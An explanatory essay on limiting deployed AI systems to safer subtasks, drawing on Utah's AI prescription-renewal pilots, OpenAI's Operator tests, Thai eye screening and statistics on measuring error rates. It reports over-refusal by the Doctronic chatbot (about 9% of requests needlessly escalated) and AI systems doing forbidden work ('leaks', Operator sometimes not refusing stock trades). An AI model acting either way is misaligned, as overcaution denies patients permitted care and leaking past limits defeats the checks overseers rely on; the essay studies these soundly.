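# Excluding the riskiest subtasks from what a deployed AI system may do

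## What it means to exclude a subtask

An organisation that deploys an AI system can forbid it from doing part of a job and let it do the rest. Usually it forbids the part where the system errs most, or where a mistake would do the most damage. The idea is older than AI. A drug label tells doctors which patients should not take the drug, and the makers of a driverless shuttle may design it for a single site and for daylight only. How much these limits improve safety depends on who does the forbidden work instead, and on whether the system actually avoids it.

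### A prescription assistant in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI chatbot from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the patient first confirms their identity on a website. The chatbot then asks about the prescription and the patient's medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription and sends the order to a local pharmacy. Under the terms summarised in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the chatbot may grant renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive drugs, or change a treatment plan, so it cannot raise the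 dose for a patient whose blood pressure pills have stopped working. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner also had to authorise every renewal.

A *subtask* is a kind of work within a larger job that someone can name, count and assign separately. Renewing a drug, starting one and changing a dose are subtasks of prescribing. Counting matters because nobody can work out which subtask causes the errors without knowing which requests belong to each one.

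The *permitted scope* is the set of subtasks, users and conditions for which an organisation may use a deployed system. Doctronic's covers about 190 common maintenance drugs. That scope applies to one deployment, so it is a poor guide to what AI prescribing systems in general may do. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a different company's system in the same state may issue first prescriptions for acne, but only for topical treatments such as creams, and not for severe cases.

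An *exclusion* is a rule that takes work out of the permitted scope. The *fallback* is whoever or whatever does that work instead, which may be nobody. When Doctronic's chatbot gets a request that needs more attention, it passes the patient to a doctor at the company's telehealth service. A patient whose drug is not on the list has to use the ordinary channels. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), covering clinicians in those channels approve refills from a queue with limited review of recent test results, and pharmacists in most states may dispense an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. The memorandum also cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so some patients have no regular doctor to go back to. The office oversees the trial and has some reason to make the alternatives look bad,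 but it concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the chatbot handles.

The *leak rate* is the share of excluded work that the AI system does anyway. If 50 requests in a month concern excluded drugs and the chatbot renews 5 of them, the leak rate is 10%. Leaks can happen without bad intent. A patient might type a brand name that isn't on the exclusion list, or ask to renew "what I take now" while taking twice the prescribed dose.

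### Ruling out a category, handing over a case

A *category exclusion*, such as "never controlled drugs", is set before the system is used and covers every request of that kind, even harmless ones. A *case exclusion* hands a single case to a person during use, because something about the patient, or the model's own uncertainty, makes the case unsuitable for the system.

Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, has both. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI may never prescribe benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must also pass a patient to a human clinician at once if it detects suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

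A category exclusion requires little of the model, because ordinary software can compare a drug's name with a list. An auditor can check afterwards that it did. However, the rule blocks the easy requests in a category along with the dangerous ones. Case exclusion blocks fewer easy requests, but it depends on detecting the risky cases. If a patient does not mention her pregnancy, an exclusion for pregnant patients will not apply.

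The choice between excluding a subtask and adding safeguards can come up drug by drug. After members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about particular medicines on Doctronic's list, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the rest of its class. For three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), it instead proposed screening questions before each refill, including questions about unusual bruising, recent use of painkillers such as aspirin, and planned surgery. A "yes" to any question would send the request to a physician. The proposal also asked for scheduled physician visits and current laboratory values for these patients.

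A system also fails when it declines work inside the permitted scope, which is called *over-refusal*. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's chatbot escalated 28% of requests to a physician, and the physicians judged 31% of those escalations, or almost 9% of all requests, overly cautious. This figure is rough because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

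### Why a small exclusion might remove a lot of harm

Both sorts of exclusion are appealing because harm often clusters in a small part of the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic's assistant handles 1,000 renewals a month, 50 of them for blood thinners, and makes 20 harmful errors, 8 of them on blood thinners. Excluding blood thinners removes 5% of the assistant's work and 40% of its harmful errors. If the errors were spread evenly across all renewals, the same exclusion would remove only one of the 20. The total reduction in harmful errors is at most 40%, because the people who take over those 50 renewals also make mistakes, which have to be counted.

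A few kinds of drug account for a large share of the harm from medicines. *Risk of Hospitalization Associated with Cardiovascular Medications in the Elderly Italian Population* cites a 2004–2005 national survey of older Americans in which three drugs accounted for a third of emergency visits for adverse drug events. Warfarin, a blood thinner, alone accounted for 17.3%. *Drug-Related Hospital Admissions via the Department of Emergency Medicine* found that drugs against blood clots made up about a quarter of the medicines behind admissions for treatment-safety problems at a Czech hospital.

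But these figures come from ordinary medical practice, and a chatbot's mistakes may be concentrated elsewhere. They are also shares of the total, so a drug will turn up often simply because very many people take it. In the American survey, drugs that a standard expert list, the Beers criteria, classed as always potentially inappropriate for older people caused only 3.6% of the visits. An organisation that excluded only those drugs would have prevented very little of the harm.

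Utah's office also uses the clustering argument to answer critics who wanted Doctronic to consult each patient's full health record before renewing anything. The office recommended against a strict requirement, partly because the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record would matter most. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but the exclusion then replaces another safeguard, so a failure of the exclusion would do more harm than if the record check were also in place.

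### Three older practices

AI systems with a formal permitted scope are recent, and there is little direct evidence on how well their limits work. Most of the available evidence comes from three older practices.

**Drug and device labels.** To sell a drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for its *intended purpose*, the use the manufacturer states in labels, instructions and promotion (the legal definitions vary). A federal labelling rule, 21 CFR 201.80, requires the label to state the drug's *indications*, the conditions or patient groups for which the regulator authorised it, and its *contraindications*, situations in which the risk of use "clearly outweighs any possible benefit". *Off-label use* is use of an authorised product outside its indications. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs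 "Off Label"* gives the common forms: a different disease, a different way of giving the drug (such as an oral solution instead of the approved capsule), or a different dose.

Doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label because the FDA regulates the product and has traditionally left the practice of medicine alone, as the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains. Similarly, the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) provides that nothing in the federal food and drug act limits a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. But it leaves in place the existing prohibition on manufacturers promoting unapproved uses. Britain's sterner guidance, *Off-label use of a medical device*, warns that anyone who departs from the manufacturer's instructions without its approval does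 so at their own risk, and that they or their employer may face claims for damages. It still allows for the rare procedure for which no suitable device exists.

This latitude serves patients whom the label leaves out, such as children when the manufacturer tested the drug only in adults. The Congressional Research Service estimates that more than half of cancer drug use is off-label. Uses outside a label therefore include some that nobody has fully evaluated and some that are known to be dangerous. Aycock, who works for a device company, argues in *The Risk of Using a Device Off-Label Versus Contraindicated* that contraindications should stay a firm boundary for this reason. The law is looser than that, at least for drugs. In *whether it's legal to prescribe against a contraindication*, the Pharmacist's Letter advises American prescribers that they may do so, at a higher risk of liability.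 AI exclusions contain the same mixture. Doctronic left all injectable drugs off its list as a precaution and hopes to add some later, whereas the proposal to drop flecainide came from a specific worry about that class of drug.

An automated vehicle's **operational design domain** is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed a driving function. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, gives the example of a vehicle designed to operate only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Under the standard, a Level 3 system does all the driving while a person stays ready to take over, and it prompts that person to intervene when it reaches the edge of its domain. A Level 4 system can bring itself to a stable stop, for example on the road's shoulder. The edge is not always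 sharp. A Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines may drive through a short stretch of faded ones by following the car ahead, and request help only if the lines stay hidden for longer. Unlike a drug label, which a doctor reads and decides whether to follow, a design domain requires the machine itself to detect when it is leaving its permitted scope. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft of those rules required manufacturers to describe the domain down to road type, weather and lighting, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

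**Selective prediction** is the statistical theory of case exclusion. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the "reject option" of Chow (1970), who worked out when a classifier should decline to decide, given the penalty for an error and the penalty for declining. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out a modern version, in which a predictor produces the answer and a selector decides whether to release it, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. Declining to answer a particular case is called *abstention*. If a model faces N questions, answers C correctly and E wrongly, and abstains on the rest, its *coverage* is (C + E)/N, the share it answers, and its *selective risk* is E/(C + E), the error rate among the answers it gives. A model that answers 80 questions out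 of 100 and gets 8 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined selective risk. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at equal coverage, because otherwise a method could look safer just by answering less.

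Doctronic's results fit this scheme loosely. Coverage was 72%, and the first reviewing physician wanted more information for 9% of the renewals the chatbot recommended. Asking for more information is not the same as finding an error, and a second physician disagreed with most of these requests.

### Whether harm falls, and whether the boundary holds

Selective risk does not measure what happens to the patients whom the chatbot turned away. The first question about an exclusion is therefore whether it lowers total harm across both the permitted and the excluded work, whoever ends up doing it. That total includes the harm done when a patient runs out of tablets while waiting weeks for an appointment, or when a tired clinician makes a mistake.

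The boundary may also fail to hold. The system can end up doing excluded work from the first day, and its permitted scope can grow later without much scrutiny. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of this "scope creep" in the Utah trial, saying that once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same examination again. Doctronic plans to widen its drug list once the system has proved safe. A cautious start ought to lead to a wider scope when good evidence supports it, but this is hard to distinguish from scope creep.

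Both questions concern a system that people use as asked, with ordinary mistakes on either side. Deliberate misuse is a separate subject that involves attackers who adapt and requires its own defences. Utah's office makes this distinction in its account of Doctronic. Outside testers who tried to break the system found potential vulnerabilities under "adversarial usage", while the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. A patient who invents a medical history to obtain opioids counts as an attacker, but a patient who forgets to mention a new heart drug does not, and neither does a doctor who prescribes off-label in good faith.

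## Finding the subtasks that cause the most harm

To find the most harmful subtasks, an organisation lists all the subtasks, tests a sample of each, and scores every error by how much damage it does and how easily someone can undo it. It then multiplies three numbers for each subtask: how often the work comes up, how often the system gets it wrong, and how bad a typical error is. The hard part is measuring these numbers, especially for rare work. The subtask with the most errors may not be among the most harmful.

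### Listing, scoring and ranking

The list of subtasks can come from a job description, but records of what people ask for give a better idea of how often each subtask comes up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an AI agent, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic's own model, Claude, scored each action's risk from 1 (no consequences if it goes wrong) to 10 (possibly substantial harm), and the company then grouped similar actions into clusters. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic warns that averages like these can hide risky uses. Counting tool calls also inflates the share of work that takes many small steps, such as editing software files.

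The figures for how often each subtask comes up should be the organisation's own. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic model of this problem, shows that a deployed system does worse than its benchmark score exactly when the organisation uses it most for the tasks it handles worst.

How finely to divide the work is a judgement call. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points to one standard list of 232 work activities and another of about 14,000 skills. Using too few categories can hide a weak spot, but each extra category needs its own test cases, and a very long list is unwieldy.

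With the list in hand, the harm from a subtask is

harm = volume × error rate × average severity of an error.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the risk of an AI agent by multiplying the last two factors, the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the expected severity of the breach. Multiplying the risk of one job by the number of jobs per month gives a monthly total. The table applies the formula to an office assistant, with invented figures.

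| Subtask | Jobs a month | Error rate | Errors | Severity of each | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting expense reports | 400 | 15% | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Answering customers' emails | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Issuing refunds | 600 | 3% | 18 | 10 | 180 |
| Deleting old customer records | 50 | 4% | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Expense reports have by far the highest error rate but do the least harm, because anyone can fix a misplaced column in a minute. Emails do the most harm, but only because there are so many of them. Excluding them would remove 41% of the harm but also 83% of the assistant's work. Deleting records causes 27% of the harm and is less than 1% of the work, so it is the obvious subtask to exclude. The two differ in harm per job (the error rate times the severity), which is 4 points for a deletion and 0.06 for an email. A safeguard, such as having a person check the drafts, is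 probably better for the emails than excluding them.

This ranking depends heavily on the severity scores, which are subjective. Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity breach a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If expense reports count as low, emails and refunds as medium, and deletions as high, deletions fall from second place to last, because two deletions count for less than dozens of smaller breaches. To avoid a similar problem with averaging, Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still get a good average.

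In real data, too, counting errors gives a different picture from weighing them by severity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, each three times, using the World Health Organization's definitions of severity. Failures to recommend something the patient needed made up 50% of all harmful errors but 77% of the severe ones. A clinic that only counted errors would see omissions and bad recommendations as equal problems. It might also miss the omissions entirely if it built its list from a log of the system's actions, because the log wouldn't include a test that nobody ordered.

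### How OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks

OpenAI used a version of this procedure for Operator, an agent that operated a web browser. The *Operator System Card* (2025) separates tasks, which are the user's goals, from actions, which are the steps towards them. Buying shoes is a task, and searching for them and completing the purchase are actions. OpenAI sorted both by how severe the possible harm was, to the user or to others, and by how easily someone could reverse it. Risky actions, such as paying, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, required safeguards such as the user's confirmation. OpenAI ruled out a few tasks altogether, including buying and selling stocks. Sorting actions as well as tasks allows narrower limits, such as letting an agent draft an email but not send it by itself.

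OpenAI also measured how often the model made mistakes without these protections. It ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the everyday uses it expected, such as purchases and managing email, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed 8 of them within a few minutes. The other 5 were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- an email sent to the wrong recipient;
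- two cases of email labels wrongly removed in bulk;
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date;
- a wrong item in a food delivery order.

Three of the five concern email, so email is a natural place to look more closely. Someone has to read each error before scoring it, because errors in the same subtask can differ in severity. The mistake in the reminder, for example, would hardly matter if the reminder were about a haircut.

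None of the five involved a stock trade or a bank transfer, and OpenAI's published error count gives no error rate for either. OpenAI told the model to refuse such work because of how bad a mistake could be, and the model did so in most tests but not all. Refusal seems to me the right policy for rare tasks where a mistake could do severe harm, because people would have to lose money before anyone had a reliable error rate.

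### How much a small sample can show

Five serious errors in 100 prompts suggests a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be well above or below that. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. If the true rate were 1.6%, 5 or more errors in 100 would turn up only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 11.3%, 5 or fewer would be equally unlikely. An organisation planning a million such tasks could therefore expect anything from about 16,000 to 113,000 serious errors.

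A run of trials without errors is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it looks. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 trials without an error. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

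Error rates measured from a random sample are least certain for rare subtasks. If blood thinners make up 5% of a clinic's renewals, a random sample of 100 renewals will contain about 5 of them. Even if the system handles all 5 correctly, its true error rate on blood thinners could be as high as 45%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for samples this small.) The remedy is to sample each subtask separately, test the rare, dangerous ones far more than their volume would suggest, and use the real volumes when calculating the ranking.

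The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real requests. Running 20 prompts five times each still covers only 20 situations, so it does not amount to 100 trials. Repeating prompts is still worthwhile, because Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt. A subtask that passes with the tester's wording may also fail with a customer's. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models score markedly lower when they have to answer every paraphrase of a question correctly than when they see only the original wording.

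### The worst of many groups

Ranking subtasks by their measured error rates also introduces a bias, because a subtask can rank among the worst by chance. Suppose an assistant has 20 subtasks, all with a true error rate of 10%, and a tester tries each one 50 times. There is about a 70% chance that at least one subtask will show 9 or more errors, a rate of 18% or higher. The tester would probably exclude it, although it is no worse than the others.

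*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that when clinical trial researchers pick a subgroup because its estimated effect is extreme, the estimate tends to be more extreme than the true effect, and an ordinary confidence interval is too narrow. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The simplest protection is to retest the subgroup on data that wasn't used to choose it.

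In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) build a procedure around this check. Before looking at the errors, they fix a list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. On half of the data, they measure the gap in error rates between questions with and without each property. They then shuffle the yes/no labels and measure again to see how large a gap chance alone can produce. A property whose gap stands out from the shuffled results must then show a gap of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on the other half of the data.

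In one test on 115 questions about documents, 20 of 34 properties initially showed a gap of 10 points or more. Only one property's gap stood out from those found with shuffled labels, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on fresh data. Genuine gaps also shrink. In an experiment with some questions deliberately made harder, the gap fell from 67 points to 48.

The check misses most moderate problems. In simulations with samples of this size, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real gap of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The rate reached 80% only for gaps of about 36 points or more. A suspicion that the check fails to confirm may therefore still be correct. If errors in a subtask are easy to undo, an organisation can keep it in scope and collect more data, but if an error could be severe, it makes more sense to exclude the subtask while testing continues.

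### Failures inside a category

All of this assumes that the list uses the right categories. In the experiment with deliberately harder questions, Repantis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. When finding the code took one lookup from the project's name, the model was wrong 7.5% of the time. When it took three, the model was wrong 65% of the time, and in several cases stopped partway and returned a code from an intermediate table. An office would call both jobs "finding the renewal code" and record an error rate of 36%, which is far from the actual rate for either job.

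Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* describes a 2023 experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance by as much as 40% on tasks within its abilities and lowered it by an average of 19 percentage points on a task outside them. More recently, Morris and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the expert average on a mathematics competition and one below the human average on visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both. This change shows that a ranking made for one version of a model may be wrong for the next, although two benchmarks are weak evidence of a trend.

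In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains why users meet a model's weak spots more often than an average suggests. He compares the model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are unsafe. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports would halve every span, and 80% of the distance would still be on the longer ones. The argument is theoretical, and real tasks do not lie along a line, but it gives a reason to weight test results by how often users request each kind of task.

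The best-known case of a model failing on one group within a category comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model was scored by AUC, the chance that it rates a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 on those who did not. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worst on the untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. The overall score was high because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had a drain.

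The paper tests three ways of finding such groups. Experts can label the subgroups they consider important in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, which is how a radiologist spotted the chest drains, but rare patterns are easy to overlook. Software can also sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. This worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one. On X-rays of limbs, the clusters barely separated the subgroups the experts had identified.

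### Searching for failing groups automatically

Automatic discovery methods have improved since then, at least on test problems with known answers. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses an image classifier that first predicts features a person can name, such as blonde hair or a lake in the background, and then classifies the image from those features. CB-SLICE takes the misclassified images, identifies the features that most affect the classifier's output, and clusters the images by its predictions for those features.

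They tested it on four image collections containing groups that classifiers were known to fail on, such as land birds photographed over water. For each known group, they took the discovered group that matched it best and checked its ten most typical images. Between 78% and 100% of those images belonged to the known group, depending on the collection and how they trained the classifier. The share was 41% to 86% for an older method, Domino, and no more than 25% for another, Spotlight. But an exclusion would apply to the whole discovered group, and when all its images were counted, the new method's share fell to between 66% and 95%.

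These scores are of little use for judging false alarms, because they include only the best match for each known group and leave out the other groups that the method produces. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some discovered groups are noise, and they judged the previously unknown ones only by inspecting examples. In one convincing example, the classifier kept reading a handwritten 3 as a 2. The method also needs a special kind of classifier and reliable feature labels, which most deployed systems lack.

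The evidence is weaker for language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a system that generates new questions from existing benchmarks and groups a model's failures into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86. Its developers take this as a sign that the clusters reflect real variety in the failures, but having more errors could also simply give the software more to divide. Repantis and colleagues ran an established search tool, SliceLine, on two public benchmarks, and it returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on one and 85% to 93% on the other. Their own check confirmed none of the properties they tested on either benchmark. SliceLine's groups did not exactly match those properties, so some may be real, but an organisation should treat the groups such a tool finds as candidates to test on fresh data.

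Some failures may not correspond to anything an organisation records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups of medical images on which a model fails do not always match the information developers have about each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) examines failures that come from properties of the image signal, which appear in no clinical record. A category exclusion for "X-rays with an unusual signal" would not be useful, so the organisation has to exclude a broader category or rely on case exclusions.

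The list of subtasks also goes out of date as systems gain new abilities. Six months after Operator, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described a successor that could run code in a terminal and connect to a user's Google Drive. The 100 prompts that OpenAI had tried on Operator could not show how often the successor would make mistakes when doing either.

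## Checking that an exclusion lowers total harm

A ranking of subtasks shows where an AI system's errors do the most harm, but not whether anyone else would do the work better. To find out whether an exclusion helps, the organisation has to compare total harm with and without it.

### The test

The comparison needs four numbers for the subtask:

- *e*, the AI system's error rate while the subtask is in scope;
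- *h*, the fallback's error rate on the same work;
- *l*, the leak rate;
- *e′*, the AI system's error rate on the work that leaks.

Suppose the subtask comes up *n* times a month and all errors are equally severe. Without an exclusion, there are *n* × *e* errors. With one, the AI system still does a share *l* of the jobs, at error rate *e′*, and the fallback does the rest at error rate *h*. The exclusion reduces errors when

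(1 − *l*)*h* + *l* *e′* < *e*.

Writing *e* as (1 − *l*)*e* + *l* *e* and rearranging gives

(1 − *l*)(*e* − *h*) > *l*(*e′* − *e*).

The left side is the gain on the jobs that move to the fallback. The right side is the loss on the jobs that leak, if the system now does them worse than before.

If the system does leaked work exactly as well as before the exclusion, the right side is zero, and the exclusion helps whenever the fallback makes fewer errors than the system. A 30% leak then reduces the benefit by 30%. So if the fallback is better than the system, a leaky exclusion can increase total harm only if the system does leaked work worse than before.

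An exclusion can easily fail to lower total harm. Suppose a supervisor approves every large refund that an assistant issues. Once the organisation forbids the assistant to issue refunds, the supervisor has nothing to approve and stops looking, so any refund the assistant still issues goes out unchecked. Users can add to the harm by describing a forbidden job as something else and leaving out details that the system needs. Utah's prescription trial carries a similar risk, because its drug list partly replaced a full record check.

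In this invented example, an assistant does 10,000 tasks a month and makes 180 errors. It makes 60 of them on its 500 high-risk tasks, an error rate of 12%, and the other 120 on the remaining 9,500 tasks. The organisation excludes the high-risk tasks and gives them to staff, who get 5% wrong.

| | Errors on the 500 tasks | Errors in all |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 60 | 180 |
| Exclusion without leaks | 25 | 145 |
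| 30% leak, leaked work at 12% | 35.5 | 155.5 |
| 30% leak, leaked work at about 28% | 60 | 180 |
| 30% leak, leaked work at 40% | 77.5 | 197.5 |

With a 30% leak, the system does 150 of the 500 tasks and the staff do 350. The benefit disappears if the system gets about 28% of the leaked tasks wrong, more than twice its old rate. This break-even rate rises to 75% with a 10% leak and falls to 19% with a 50% leak. If less than about 7% of the work leaks, this exclusion cannot increase the number of errors, even if the system gets every leaked task wrong.

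The error rates *e* and *h* must describe the same jobs. A clinic that compares a chatbot's errors on blood thinners with its doctors' errors on all prescriptions will probably overrate the doctors. If errors differ in severity, both rates must also be weighted by severity, because a fallback that makes fewer mistakes may make more serious ones.

### Waiting, and work that nobody does

The test so far assumes that the fallback does all the work that does not leak, and does it promptly. To drop that assumption, let *u* be the share of the excluded work that nobody does, *k* the harm of leaving one job undone, and *d* the average harm of waiting for the fallback. Both kinds of harm are measured in errors, so if *k* is 0.5, two undone jobs do as much harm as one error. The exclusion lowers total harm when

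(1 − *l* − *u*)(*h* + *d*) + *u* *k* + *l* *e′* < *e*.

Suppose again that 30% of the tasks leak and have the old error rate of 12%, but that another 10% are never done. Suppose also that two undone tasks do as much harm as one error, and that waiting does as much harm as one extra error per 100 tasks the staff handle. The leaked tasks then produce 18 errors, the 50 undone tasks count as 25, the staff make 15 errors on the remaining 300, and waiting adds 3. The total is 61, compared with 60 without the exclusion, so a rule that saved 24.5 errors a month before undone tasks and waiting were counted now does slightly more harm than good. None of these assumptions is extreme. In Utah, about a fifth of adults have no primary care provider, so an undone share of 10% would not be surprising there.

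Organisations easily overlook these harms because they don't appear in the AI system's logs. Excluded work can also take so much of the fallback's time that its other work suffers, and the formula doesn't account for that.

### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

Several of these drawbacks appeared when clinics in Thailand used Google's eye-screening software. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had around 4.5 million patients but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to 10 weeks. The software could in principle give an answer in under 10 minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used it for *A Human-Centered Evaluation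 of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

Google had built a case exclusion into the software, which rejected photographs below a certain quality to keep its results accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph and thought the trip unnecessary.

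Nurses also spent time retaking and editing rejected photographs. Okolo (2020) points out in *AI in the "Real World"* that this lengthened visits at clinics whose staff already had too many patients. The exclusion therefore slowed screening for people whose photographs were fine. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that slow internet connections made the delays worse, since each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

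The new fallback was worse for patients because they had to travel, whereas under the earlier system they went home and a specialist received the photograph. Patients who had no car or could not take another day off work might never go. Andrew Ng notes in *From Proof of Concept to Production* that some patients avoided the screening itself because a result might send them straight to a hospital that was slow and expensive to reach.

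Observation and interviews can uncover such problems, but they cannot establish whether more people lost their sight. Rejecting a blurred image is sensible in itself, because a wrong all-clear could leave a serious case untreated. The weak point was what happened after the rejection, so Google began workshops in which nurses, camera operators and specialists designed new procedures. One idea was to train nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

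*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger Thai study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where regional specialists read every image after the software did, as a safeguard. The software detected 91.4% of the cases of sight-threatening disease and the specialists detected 84.8%, with almost the same false alarm rates. The software's miss rate (*e*) was therefore 8.6% and the specialists' (*h*) was 15.2%, so moving typical images from the software to these specialists would have meant more missed disease.

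These averages are a poor guide to the blurred images, which may have been harder for both. The study also reports that 31.5% of patients were referred, but this figure combines referrals for unreadable images, signs of disease and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many patients were referred only because their images were rejected. Google and a Bangkok hospital funded the work.

### Hard cases and lost practice

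An exclusion also changes the fallback's job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge considers industrial plants where machines handled normal running and a human operator took over when something went wrong. She argues that designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

Bainbridge expected these operators to get worse at their work. Manual skills fade without practice, so a former expert may be a beginner again after a long time monitoring a machine. Yet the operator takes over when something is wrong with the process, which demands more skill than usual. A person who steps in suddenly also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a sense of it. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills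 their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would never learn.

As a remedy, she proposed regular practice, either by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. She observed that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

The argument applies more strongly to case exclusions than to category exclusions. If a clinic's doctors handle every blood-thinner renewal, they keep up their skill with those drugs. But a doctor who receives only the few cases the model declines sees unusual patients without ordinary ones to compare them to, and has no easy work between the hard decisions.

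The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. At four Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations without AI before the technology was introduced, and in 22.4% of those without AI afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

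If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 6 more patients per 100. An increase of that size could cancel the benefit of most exclusions. In the worked example, if the staff's error rate rose from 5% to 11%, the exclusion would prevent only 5 errors instead of 35, even without leaks.

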